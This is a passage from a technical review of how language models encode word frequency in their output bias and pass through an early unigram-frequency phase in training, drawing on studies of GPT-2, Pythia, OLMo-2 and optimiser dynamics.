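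The direction of b accounts for part of these vectors' known tendency to point somewhat the same way. In BERT base, the average cosine between two tokens' vectors is 0.15, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. After Kobayashi and colleagues removed the component along b from every vector, the average fell to 0.09.

They also measured the angle between b and BERT base's hidden states just before the layer adds b. The absolute cosine averaged 0.08, and they conclude that the frequency bias does not exist in the hidden states before the output layer. This conclusion is too strong, because two random vectors with 768 coordinates would average about 0.03, so the hidden states do have some component along b. Cosine also ignores length, and a long hidden state with a small cosine can change the logits as much as a short constant vector does.

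Fine-tuning changes which words the constant term u_w · b makes more likely. Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine-learning papers, whose common words differ from those of general web text. The rank correlation of u_w · b with word frequencies in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, and the correlation with frequencies in the original training text fell from 0.78 to 0.73. They attribute the shift to the frequency information in b. But u_w · b also depends on the unembedding matrix, which fine-tuning normally changes too, so it is impossible to tell from the correlations whether the shift came from b or the matrix.

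### Turning the constant down

Since b favours common words, weakening it should make a model's writing more varied. Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied b by a factor λ between 0 and 1 while GPT-2 continued texts from their first ten words. The main experiment used top-p sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches 90%.

They measured diversity as the share of distinct word sequences among all sequences of one to four words. They measured quality with perplexity and MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing.

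| Model | λ | Diversity | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 19.4 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 24.1 |
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 65.9 |
| GPT-2 large | 1 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 12.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 12.9 |
| GPT-2 large | 0 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 11.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 11.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 12.1 |

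In GPT-2 small, quality fell sharply as variety increased. Removing b completely lowered diversity too, as the model began to repeat itself and to write ungrammatical strings full of proper nouns. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the suppression of punctuation and the end-of-text marker, both very common tokens, may be part of the cause. In the two largest models, diversity and MAUVE both rose slightly at some settings, while perplexity hardly changed.

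Kobayashi and colleagues' explanation is that large models predict rare words in context about as accurately as common ones, so making rare words likelier does little harm. But the same λ is a much smaller change in a large model, because b affects its predictions less. Reducing λ to 0.6 in GPT-2 small raises the loss by 0.31 bits per token, while reducing it to 0.5 in GPT-2 large raises the loss by only 0.02. A fair test would compare changes of equal size. The gains in MAUVE are also small, at 0.01 and 0.02, and they disappear when the models sample from the full distribution instead of its most likely part. In that setting, halving b lowered GPT-2 XL's MAUVE score from 0.82 to 0.61. Top-p sampling probably hides much of the damage by discarding the unlikely tokens that a weaker b has made more probable.

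Judging by the perplexities, b seems to give word frequency about the right weight in GPT-2. If b pushed too hard towards common words, weakening it a little should improve the predictions, but perplexity was worse than with the full constant at every value of λ that Kobayashi and colleagues report. The existence of b is therefore not evidence that the model overweights frequency.

### The same correction in unbalanced classification

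Kobayashi and colleagues compare b with logit adjustment, a method for classifiers whose training examples come mostly from a few classes. Such a classifier can get a low error rate by choosing common classes and ignoring rare ones. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (2020), Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues aim instead for a low balanced error, which is the error rate within each class, averaged over classes. A class with ten examples then counts as much as one with ten thousand.

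The best choice under this measure is the class y with the highest P(y | x) / P(y), where x is the input and P(y) is the class's share of the data. In logarithms, this means subtracting log P(y) from the logit. Suppose a context in the four-word language gives the words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing each probability by the word's frequency gives 1, 0.8, 1.6 and 0.8, so the adjusted choice is the third word, although the first is more than twice as probable.

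Menon and colleagues make the correction either after training, by subtracting the log-frequencies from the classifier's logits, or during training, by adding them to the logits and then leaving them out at prediction time. In both versions they can multiply the log-frequencies by a constant to adjust the strength of the correction. Subtracting afterwards changes the classifier's choices without changing what it has learned, so its success depends on the quality of the original probabilities, as *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) points out.

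According to Kobayashi and colleagues, b acts like the log-frequencies that Menon and colleagues add during training, and removing b from a trained model is like leaving out those log-frequencies after training. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that transformers seem to learn something similar to minimising the balanced error. The comparison helps explain the removal experiments, but GPT-2 normally keeps b when it predicts, and its training minimises ordinary cross-entropy, in which common words count for more. Also, b does not hold all the frequency information, so removing it only partly corrects for frequency.

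Meister and colleagues' translation models match Menon and colleagues' method much more closely. The models' output bias started at the log-frequencies and barely changed, so the rest of the network trained with almost exactly the fixed additions that the method prescribes. Removing the bias then completes the method. A second explanation of why the correct token got a higher probability when it was rare is therefore that the remaining network estimated how strongly the context pointed to each word, regardless of how common the word was.

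### Larger models and models without the constant

The effect of b shrinks quickly with model size in GPT-2, but the larger models still encode word frequency. Without b, the average predictions of GPT-2 XL still match the word frequencies closely, with a divergence of 0.17, so the information must reach the logits another way.

Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, show what that way could be. If the logits do not vary too much between contexts, the logarithm of a token's average probability is approximately

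log (average probability of w) ≈ u_w · h̄ + constant

where h̄ is the hidden state averaged over many contexts. In GPT-2, h̄ is the sum of b and the average of z, the part that depends on the context. Even a quantity that varies from context to context can have an average far from zero. If the average of z points along the frequency direction, it favours common tokens just as b does, and the network has less need of b.

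Cho and colleagues tested the formula by predicting each token's average log-probability from its row in the unembedding matrix. The rows explained 89% of the variance in both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, 86% in a Pythia model (2.8 billion parameters) and 88% in GPT-J (6 billion). The rows of GPT-2 XL are as well ordered by frequency as those of GPT-2 small, even though b has far less effect in the larger model.

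They also edited the rows of randomly chosen tokens along this direction, aiming to multiply or divide each token's average probability by up to 20. The result typically missed the intended factor by about 20% in GPT-2 small, but by nearly a factor of two in GPT-2 XL. The direction therefore controls how often a model predicts a token, though less precisely in the larger model.

The choice of optimiser may also affect where a network stores frequency. Menon and colleagues trained image classifiers on data in which the most common class had 100 times as many examples as the rarest. When they used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, common classes ended up with longer weight vectors. With Adam, the lengths were unrelated to class frequency or even shorter for common classes, although classifiers trained with the two optimisers had similar balanced errors. Kobayashi and colleagues examined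 only the constants of the output layer in BERT and GPT-2, so their finding does not establish where other transformers store word frequency.

Many later models do not have the constant. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that the Pythia models still add a constant vector, as GPT-2 does. Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models instead use RMSNorm, which rescales the hidden state without subtracting its mean or adding a constant. In such models, a steady bias towards common words has to come from the hidden state, and in some of them it comes from a few coordinates that take extreme values for almost every input.

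## How long the frequency phase lasts, 2023–2025

Word frequencies can stay in a model's output layer permanently, but they dominate its predictions only briefly. From 2023 onwards, researchers measured how long this phase lasts in repeated training runs and in families of models, some with billions of parameters. In the Pythia family, predictions come closest to the unigram distribution by about step 256 of 143,000, then move away from it until about step 2,000. They still depend somewhat on word frequency at the end of training.

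### Five runs of one small model

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters five times, each with different starting weights and a different order of the text. Each run took a million steps of about 33,000 tokens. At 222 checkpoints per run, they recorded the surprisal of the same million tokens of held-out web text. Each resulting curve follows a single token in a single context, whereas Chang and Bergen's 2021 curves averaged over many occurrences of a word.

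After 100 training steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the continuations contained the phrase "of the first", and by step 10,000 most were coherent sentences.

The 99.8% figure overstates how lopsided the models' predictions were. Chang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which raises every probability to the power of 1/0.3 before rescaling. At this setting, a token with five times the probability of another becomes more than 200 times as likely to appear.

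The phase was timed by correlating the models' surprisals with those of n-gram models built from the training text. The correlation with unigrams peaked around step 1,000, after 33 million tokens. The correlations with bigrams, 3-grams, 4-grams and 5-grams peaked later, in that order.

By step 1,000, however, the models were already writing stock phrases, which takes some use of context, so they were not ignoring context altogether when the correlation peaked. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) point out in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that correlation also ignores scale. In the four-word language used earlier, with frequencies of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, halving every log-frequency and rescaling gives probabilities of 0.37, 0.26, 0.18 and 0.18. The logarithms of these probabilities correlate perfectly with the log-frequencies, but the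 KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.06 bits rather than zero.

### Which tokens a model learns early and which it forgets

Chang and colleagues summarised each token's curve with five measures. For age of acquisition, they kept Chang and Bergen's halfway mark but applied it to a smoothed curve. Forgetting is the sum of all later rises in the smoothed curve. The other measures are the average and variability of surprisal over the last quarter of training, and the difference between runs. The table shows how much of the variation in each measure a regression explains, first using only the token's log-frequency and then adding other features of the token and its context.

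| Measure | Log-frequency alone | Added by 5-gram probability | All six features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of acquisition | 76.3% | 0.1% | 78.1% |
| Final surprisal | 26.8% | 32.5% | 61.2% |
| Late variability | 24.8% | 5.0% | 31.5% |
| Difference between runs | 19.5% | 4.2% | 28.1% |
| Forgetting | 8.3% | 14.9% | 27.2% |

Models learn common tokens earlier, predict them better by the end of training and forget them less. The age-of-acquisition figure warrants the same caution as in the 2021 study, because very common tokens can count as learned during the frequency phase.

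An early age of acquisition can mean that the model never learned the token. Chang and colleagues found 122 cases in both the earliest 1% by age of acquisition and the lowest 1% by 5-gram probability. In 89% of them, surprisal reached its minimum within the first 1,000 steps and later rose and fluctuated widely. In 96%, surprisal never improved on chance by more than 5%.

Forgetting is similarly ambiguous, because a token's surprisal can rise while the model's predictions improve overall. A model that starts to use context gives common words less probability wherever the context makes them unlikely. When such a word does appear in an unlikely place, its surprisal is higher than it was in the frequency phase. This would explain why forgetting depends more on a token's 5-gram probability than on its frequency. In 92% of 269 cases with a lot of forgetting but a very low final surprisal, surprisal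 rose suddenly by more than 2.5 bits and the model later reversed the rise.

These ups and downs recur across training runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to 99.93% of other tokens' curves. Overall, the five models were most alike almost exactly when their surprisals best matched the unigram frequencies. They then diverged until near the 5-gram peak, and slowly became more similar again.

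### Step numbers for the Pythia models

The research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of open transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models trained on the Pile, a 300-billion-token collection of English text, in steps of about 2.1 million tokens. Their public checkpoints include steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, which makes them well suited to studying a short early phase of training.

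Fehlauer and colleagues used five training runs for each of the five smallest model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. They measured the KL divergence between runs on 4,662 tokens of held-out text and compared the models' predictions with the uniform and unigram distributions.

| Steps | Predictions | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | near-uniform | barely changes |
| 16–256 | shift from uniform to unigram | rises sharply |
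| 256–2,000 | move away from unigram | falls sharply |
| after 2,000 | depend increasingly on context | rises slowly, and faster in larger models |

The loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the runs got better at predicting text while becoming less alike, because each began to use context in its own way. The smallest models finished training about as far apart as they had started. On rare tokens, the runs ended further apart than before training, when all of them gave every token nearly the same probability.

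Up to step 256, runs also diverged by nearly the same amount in every context, which is consistent with predictions that hardly depend on context. The boundaries are approximate because, with checkpoints only at steps 128, 256 and 512, a turning point placed at 256 could lie anywhere between 128 and 512.

### Text that contains only word frequencies

These comparisons all use ordinary text, where the predictions of a model that uses context well also correlate with word frequency. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) removed this ambiguity by changing the text.

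Belrose and colleagues were testing the distributional simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple statistics of their training data before more complex ones. For images, the simplest statistics are average pixel values, followed by the covariances between pairs of pixels. When they edited photographs so that these averages and covariances matched another class, one type of network assigned over 40% of them to that class after about 1,000 training steps, where chance would give 10%. They also proved that the corresponding statistics for text are n-gram frequencies. If the bias holds for text, a language model should rely first on the frequencies of single tokens and then on the frequencies of token pairs.

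Belrose and colleagues counted single tokens and pairs of adjacent tokens in the Pile, then used the counts to generate artificial sequences of 2,049 tokens. They drew each token in the unigram sequences independently according to its frequency, while each token in the bigram sequences depended only on the one before it. They then measured the loss of Pythia models of every size on both kinds of text throughout training.

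In a unigram sequence, the preceding tokens carry no information about the next one. With p again the unigram distribution, the expected loss splits into entropy and KL divergence as it does for a predictor without context, except that the model's prediction q(· | c) can now vary with the context c:

H(p) + average over contexts c of KL(p ‖ q(· | c))

The entropy H(p) is 2.89 bits per byte for the Pile. Any use of context to predict the next token adds to the second part. Suppose a model of the four-word language gives the third word a probability of 0.8 in some context, and the others 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. These probabilities may be correct in real text, but if the next word is drawn from the frequencies alone, the expected loss is 3.32 bits, compared with 1.75 for the frequency baseline.

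In Pythia, the loss on unigram and bigram sequences reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, with the unigram minimum first, then rose until about step 1,000. The loss on real text kept falling over the same period because the models had begun to use context, which misled them on random text. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenters controlled what the context could contribute. However, strings of random words look nothing like the training text, so a model may treat them unusually. Fehlauer and colleagues measured the smaller models on real text, which avoids this problem, and found the turning point at about the same step.

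After step 1,000, the loss on the artificial text fell again. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, the ability to pick up patterns from earlier text in the sequence. They checked by measuring the loss at each position, which made little difference in early checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model. On unigram sequences, the loss was somewhat lower at later positions by step 1,000, and the gap grew after step 8,000. On bigram sequences, the gap appeared only after step 8,000. A large trained model can thus have a low loss on random words because it infers from a long run of them that frequency is the best predictor, not because it has returned to the frequency phase.

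### The same order in three architectures

The largest comparison is by Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, and covers 1,418 model instances, each being one checkpoint of one training run. They used all the Pythia sizes and two sizes of GPT-2 trained on OpenWebText. They also trained 18 small models of their own on OpenWebText for 4,000 steps, six for each of three architectures:

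- a transformer of the Pythia type, with 160 million parameters;
- Mamba, with 130 million, which carries a compressed state through the text instead of using attention;
- RWKV, with 169 million, a recurrent network designed so that training can run in parallel.

All three architectures were trained on the same text in the same order. For the main analysis, Michaelov and colleagues took 77,999 words, each in a different web sentence that was not in the training data, and recorded the probability each model gave to the word.

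In every kind of model, the correlation between the model's log-probabilities and those of n-grams peaked first for unigrams, then for each longer n-gram in order, up to n = 5. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of the 18 new models correlated with each other at 0.93 or more at every checkpoint compared, even across architectures. The order of the peaks therefore does not depend on attention, which Mamba and RWKV lack.

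Single correlations cannot separate the influences, because words with a high 5-gram probability are often common words too. Michaelov and colleagues therefore fitted a regression at each checkpoint:

log p(w | c) ≈ β₀ + β₁ log p₁(w) + β₂ log p₅(w | last four words) + β₃ sim(w, c)

Here p₁ is the word's frequency and p₅ is its 5-gram probability. The last term is the similarity in meaning between the word and its context. They computed it as the cosine between the word's vector in a standard set of word vectors and a weighted average of the context's word vectors. They put all the variables on a common scale so that the coefficients are comparable.

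The coefficients go through three phases:

1. The frequency coefficient rises steeply from about zero to its peak. The similarity coefficient rises too, while the 5-gram coefficient dips slightly below zero.
2. The frequency coefficient falls and the 5-gram coefficient rises sharply.
3. Both change more slowly and begin to settle.

These phases begin at different steps in different models. For the smaller Pythia models, Fehlauer and colleagues' divergence measurements suggest a rise between about steps 16 and 256, then a steep decline until about step 2,000.

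When the frequency coefficient peaks, the regression explains between 86% and 98% of the variance in a model's log-probabilities. This share then drops as the coefficient falls, but it is never less than half, even in the largest models. The drop is greatest in the largest Pythia models, which suggests that their predictions come to depend on cues the regression does not include. The results hardly changed when Michaelov and colleagues took the n-gram counts from the other training corpus, or when they tested the regression on 39,474 further words.

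### Steps, tokens and model size

The number of tokens seen does not by itself determine when the phases begin. Pythia trained on about four times as many tokens per step as the OpenWebText models. If the phases began after a fixed number of tokens, the OpenWebText models should have needed about four times as many steps as Pythia, but they generally needed fewer. Chang and colleagues' runs also show a mismatch between timing and token count.

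| Models | Measure | Tokens per step | Closest to the unigram distribution | Tokens seen by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters (Chang and colleagues) | correlation | 33,000 | about step 1,000 | 33 million |
| Pythia, 14 million to 12 billion (Belrose and colleagues) | loss on unigram text | 2.1 million | steps 64–256 | 130–540 million |
| Pythia, 14 to 410 million (Fehlauer and colleagues) | KL divergence | 2.1 million | about step 256 | 540 million |

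The GPT-2 runs took more steps than Pythia to get through the frequency phase, but far fewer tokens. The different measures explain some of this, but they are unlikely to explain a factor of four or more in opposite directions. The number of steps is the better rough guide, but it does not transfer exactly from one training set-up to another.

Larger Pythia models generally enter the phases earlier. The regression explains at least half the variance from step 256 in the 14-million-parameter model, from step 128 in the 31-million model and from step 64 in all the larger ones. The three smallest models share a learning rate, so it cannot explain the differences between them. Of the two GPT-2 sizes trained on OpenWebText, however, the smaller entered the phases earlier.

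The learning rate may also have an influence, because developers usually raise it gradually over the first steps of training, and the frequency phase falls within this warm-up. Fehlauer and colleagues think the tiny early learning rates may explain why almost nothing happens before step 16, and they warn that the warm-up could also distort the later timing. Belrose and colleagues trained versions of the 14- and 70-million-parameter models with a warm-up of 14,300 steps, a tenth of the full run, and found no consistent effect on the overall shape of the curves. The warm-up is therefore unlikely to create the phase, but it could still shift its timing. The random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, made very little difference.

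### Peak, decline and remainder

When the frequency phase ends depends on what counts as its end. The peak is over by about step 256 in Pythia, or 0.2% of training, and it came after 0.1% in Chang and colleagues' runs. The steep decline takes longer, ending around step 2,000 in the smaller Pythia models, or 1.4% of training. Both stretches look long on the logarithmic axes that these papers use.

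The third answer is that frequency keeps some influence throughout training. In Michaelov and colleagues' regression, the frequency coefficient stays above zero for the rest of training, even though the regression also includes 5-gram probability. The frequency coefficient remains larger for small models, while large models' predictions depend more on 5-gram probability. Large models thus move further from the unigram distribution on real text, although Belrose and colleagues found that they are better at returning to it when the text is random.

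Michaelov and colleagues conclude that trained models overweight frequency, giving common words more probability than their 5-gram probabilities warrant. The regression does not fully establish this, because 5-gram probabilities are imperfect estimates of what the context warrants. Suppose a sequence of four words occurs only three times in the training text, followed by a different word each time. Simple counting gives each of those three words a probability of one third. With so few examples, a good predictor would shift some probability towards words that are common in general, so it would have a positive frequency coefficient without making any mistake. Michaelov and colleagues' method falls back on shorter n-grams only when a sequence never occurs, not when it is rare. The coefficient shows a dependence on frequency beyond 5-gram counts, but some unknown part of that dependence may be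 error.

### Newer models and missing checkpoints

Measuring the phase in more recent models is difficult because few developers publish checkpoints from the first few hundred steps. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied a related preference in OLMo-2, an open family with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They asked the models to complete sentences such as "among the two countries France and Brazil, the larger country is". France appears about three times as often in the training text, but Brazil is larger. At each checkpoint, they fitted a regression to predict the model's choice from how often each name had occurred in training so far, its position in the prompt, and the true answer.

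At the first checkpoint used for the 32-billion-parameter model, after 1,000 steps, frequency mattered more than position or the true answer in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller or earlier item. The more frequent name is usually wrong in those versions, so the model was not simply using frequency as a clue to size. Later in training, position became more important, and then the true answer, though not in every task.

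To see what happened before step 1,000, Chan and colleagues retrained the 1-billion-parameter model from scratch. Frequency was already dominant at step 200 for most of their nine tasks. For the areas of countries, removing frequency from the regression lowered accuracy by 5.2 percentage points at step 200, 8.3 at step 400 and 6.0 at step 1,000.

A choice between two names is a much narrower measure than a comparison with the whole unigram distribution. A model that predicts from token frequency alone would favour the more common name, but so could a model that uses context well everywhere else. Judging by Pythia, most predictions depend substantially on context by step 1,000, so the preference for common names may outlast the frequency phase.

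Chan and colleagues' own small, 163-million-parameter models add evidence about the cause. Their preference for frequent names peaked at step 200 and faded by step 1,000. It was much weaker when the researchers selected training text that mentioned all countries about equally often, although this selection also changed the topics of the text. With ordinary text, the models were still slightly more accurate late in training when the right answer was the more frequent name. Part of that gap may exist because the other pairs are harder. Frequently mentioned countries tend to be larger, and pairs in which the smaller country is mentioned more often probably have more similar areas.

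*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses an earlier checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, taken after a billion tokens of training, or about 240 steps. On Pythia's timetable, this would fall close to the frequency peak, but the study compares the model with brain activity, not word frequencies. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sampled OLMo-2 and its successor OLMo-3 only about every 20 billion tokens, far too rarely to catch the phase. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that no OLMo-3 checkpoints are available from the period in which Pythia first learns word forms, roughly its first 100 million tokens, or 50 steps.

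## Why frequency is learned first, 2024–2026

In every architecture researchers compared, predictions first approach the word frequencies and later reflect the preceding text. This may be because, from the first training step, every context shifts the output towards common words, while the updates specific to each context differ.

### The first training step

The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases. Gradient descent moves each weight a small distance in the opposite direction. For the output bias b_w, the gradient at one position is p(w | c) − 1 if w is the next token and p(w | c) if it is not. Averaging over the whole text gives

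gradient for b_w = average predicted probability of w − frequency of w

In the four-word language used earlier, the frequencies are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. A network that starts from uniform guesses gives each word a probability of 0.25, so the gradients for the words' biases are −0.25, 0, 0.125 and 0.125. The first step raises the bias of the most common word, leaves the second word's bias unchanged and lowers those of the two rare words. With a learning rate of 1, the loss falls from 2 bits to 1.88, almost halfway to the frequency baseline of 1.75 bits, although the network has learned nothing about context.

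The gradient on the output bias is zero when the model's average predicted probability for each token equals that token's frequency, even if the network still has much to learn about context. The frequency baseline meets this condition, and so does a perfect language model, whose predictions vary with context but average out to the token frequencies.

### Networks without an output bias

A network without an output bias receives the same push through its hidden states. The gradient for row u_w of the unembedding matrix is the prediction error for w multiplied by the hidden state h, averaged over all positions. Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary, h̄ the average hidden state, and h̄_w the average over only those positions where w comes next. If all predictions start at 1/V, the first step with learning rate η changes the row by

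η [p(w) h̄_w − h̄ / V]

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, derive this expression for a linear classifier whose weights start at zero. Real networks start with small random weights, so for them it is an approximation. Writing d_w for the difference h̄_w − h̄ separates frequency from context:

change in u_w = η [p(w) − 1/V] h̄ + η p(w) d_w

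In the four-word language, the factors in front of h̄ are 0.25, 0, −0.125 and −0.125 times the learning rate, which are also the changes to the output biases. All contexts share h̄, so the h̄ term raises the logits of common words wherever the hidden state has a positive component along h̄. The d_w term depends on how the contexts before w differ from the average context. It raises w's logit in some contexts and lowers it in others, and the d_w terms sum to zero over the whole vocabulary.

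The frequency part dominates if the hidden states are similar. If hidden states have equal length and an average cosine of 0.9 between them, their mean accounts for 90% of their squared length. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, measured this cosine in four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, it was 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. They compared the hidden states for eight tokens that a model generated after the same question, so the cosine may be lower across unrelated texts.

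Learning the frequencies can itself make hidden states more alike. If the final normalisation layer adds a constant vector, the gradient for that vector is the sum of all the rows u_w, each weighted by w's average predicted probability minus its frequency. Gradient descent therefore moves the constant towards the rows of common tokens, while those rows move towards the average hidden state. In the January 2026 blog post *Unigram toy model is surprisingly rich*, Ziming Liu trained a network made only of token vectors on pairs of unrelated tokens, so it could learn only their frequencies. The vectors collapsed towards a few directions, more so at higher learning rates.

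A language model's average hidden state can still encode token frequency when the model has an output bias. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model whose average hidden state favours common tokens such as "and", "the" and the comma. Adding a learned output bias to a 50-million-parameter version reduced the length of this average state by only 6%, although the bias came to favour the same tokens. The paper suggests that the average state has other uses, such as setting the scale for normalisation.

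### What is left to learn at the frequency baseline

When a network's predictions equal the word frequencies in every context, the frequency part of the gradient is zero but the context part remains. The next step changes row u_w of the output matrix by ηp(w)d_w, where η is the learning rate and d_w is the average hidden state before word w minus the average over all contexts. Training can therefore continue as long as the hidden states before different words differ on average. The current token is the easiest source of such differences, because a transformer's skip connections carry its vector directly to the last layer. Using it gives bigram probabilities, which fits the observed order of learning, with unigrams before bigrams.

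A theoretical result seems to contradict the frequency phase, however. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, proved that in a transformer made only of attention layers, with very small starting weights, the output matrix learns bigrams from the first step. For a current token i and a next token j, the change is proportional to

p(i) [p(j | i) − 1/V]

The theoretical model has no separate frequency phase because it gives every token its own coordinate, so the vectors of different tokens are at right angles. Summing the expression over all current tokens i gives p(j) − 1/V, the same push that an output bias receives. A network whose hidden states are nearly parallel barely distinguishes the current tokens, so it mainly learns this sum.

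Kunstner and colleagues describe a similar contrast in a toy problem. When each class has its own coordinate, the loss falls for every class from the start. Adding a bias term makes the loss on rare classes rise at first, as the surprisal of "lollipop" did in Chang and Bergen's LSTM. The frequency phase therefore seems to need both uneven frequencies and something that all contexts share.

### Three explanations and what they predict

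The gradient calculation covers only the start of training. It does not determine how closely a network matches the word frequencies before it begins to rely on context, or how long that takes. Researchers have offered three explanations, which are compatible but make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| A few very common items dominate the gradient | Making frequencies more even weakens the phase |
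| The output layer learns before attention does | Giving the network working attention from the start shortens the phase |
| The gradient is close to zero at the frequency baseline | The loss levels off near the entropy of the unigram distribution |

### Changing the frequencies

For tokens, the prediction about even frequencies is partly true by definition. If all tokens were equally common, predicting them by frequency would be the same as guessing uniformly, so a network could not visibly move from one to the other.

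The small models that Chan and colleagues trained showed an early preference for frequently mentioned entities, such as countries. In controlled experiments published in November 2026, they changed the training text to see what this preference depends on. The text mixed artificial sentences saying which of two countries was larger with natural text, in which some countries appear far more often than others. In OLMo-2's training text, for example, China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million.

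They first varied the share of artificial sentences from zero to 1% of 1.1 billion tokens. This made essentially no difference to the models' early preference for frequent names, but it affected whether and when the models learned to compare the countries' areas. The models learned this only when the share was at least 0.1%, starting at about step 2,500 with a 0.1% share and within the first 1,000 steps with a 1% share.

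Changing how often each name appeared did affect the preference. Chan and colleagues made the names about equally frequent in the natural text, the artificial sentences, both or neither. When the natural text kept its usual skew, the preference was strong whether or not the artificial sentences were balanced. Balancing the natural text weakened the preference but also changed the topics. Balancing the artificial sentences too, which changed only the names in them, nearly removed the preference.

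Entity frequency is different from token frequency. Even when countries appeared equally often, words such as "the" and "of" were still far more common than other words, so the models may have gone through the same unigram phase in all these experiments. The results are causal evidence that skewed data produces an early preference for common items, but they do not test the unigram phase.

Kunstner and colleagues changed class frequencies directly in the training data of image classifiers. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten classes of similar size, gradient descent and the Adam optimiser both brought the training loss to zero. They then added about 10,000 classes of five images each, made by copying digits and adding a barcode in the corner, so that half the images belonged to rare classes. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam made progress on both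 halves.

### Why rare words are slow under gradient descent

Kunstner and colleagues saw the same difference in GPT-2 small trained on Wikipedia. They sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each made up about a tenth of the text. Stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on the rare-token groups, while Adam made progress on every group.

Common words are learned faster because the gradient contains the factor p(w). In a simplified problem where each word has its own weight, every step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηp(w), where η is the learning rate. With η = 1, ten steps reduce the error to 0.1% of its starting value for a word with a frequency of 0.5, but only to 99% for a word with a frequency of 0.001. A learning rate high enough to speed up the rare word would make the updates for the common one unstable.

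The problem also appears when each step uses all the training data, so it is not explained by small batches leaving out rare classes by chance. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss improved gradient descent's performance.

Kunstner and colleagues proved that, in a toy problem where every class has a distinct input, the loss on a class falls in proportion to 1/(frequency × time). A class 1,000 times rarer therefore takes 1,000 times as long to reach the same loss. They also analysed sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount, and showed that its speed does not depend on class frequency. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so it behaves much like sign descent, but the proof does not cover Adam.

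Slow learning of rare words cannot be the whole cause of the frequency phase. Meister and colleagues trained their translation models with Adam, and those models still passed through the phase. In the four-word language, the first step of sign descent would change the biases by +η, 0, −η and −η. In a vocabulary of 30,004 tokens that follow Zipf's law, it would raise the biases of the 2,756 most common tokens by η and lower all the others by η. This first step reflects the frequencies only crudely, but later steps keep adjusting the biases until the average predictions match the frequencies. Models trained with Adam therefore still move towards the frequency baseline, though by a different route.

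Rare words keep more of their random starting vectors. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that the vectors of frequent words settle earlier, and that only the 100 most common words have final vectors with no correlation to their starting values. A single occurrence changes a rare word's vector more than a common word's, but rare words occur far less often.

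### Attention waits for the output layer

A transformer needs attention to use anything beyond the current token. Attention can learn which positions are useful only if information from those positions already affects the output.

Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, published in October, analysed this dependence in a one-layer network that decides whether a string contains a particular symbol. Each symbol i has an output weight β_i and receives a share γ_i of the attention. The network's output is the sum of γ_i β_i over all symbols, minus one. Raising the attention score of symbol i changes the output at the rate

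γ_i (β_i − Σ_j γ_j β_j)

If all the output weights are equal, this rate is zero for every symbol. Moving attention from one symbol to another then has no effect, so gradient descent does not shift attention toward any symbol.

Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that training only the attention or only the output weights of this network fails for some target symbols. Training the attention for one step and then the output weights also fails for some targets. The network can learn the task if the output weights are trained for one step, then the attention for one step, then the output weights again. The table gives the average test accuracy over 50 runs on this task and on a second one, in which the network must predict the next symbol from pairs seen earlier in the same sequence.

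| Order of training | Finding a symbol | Predicting from earlier pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts together | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.16 |
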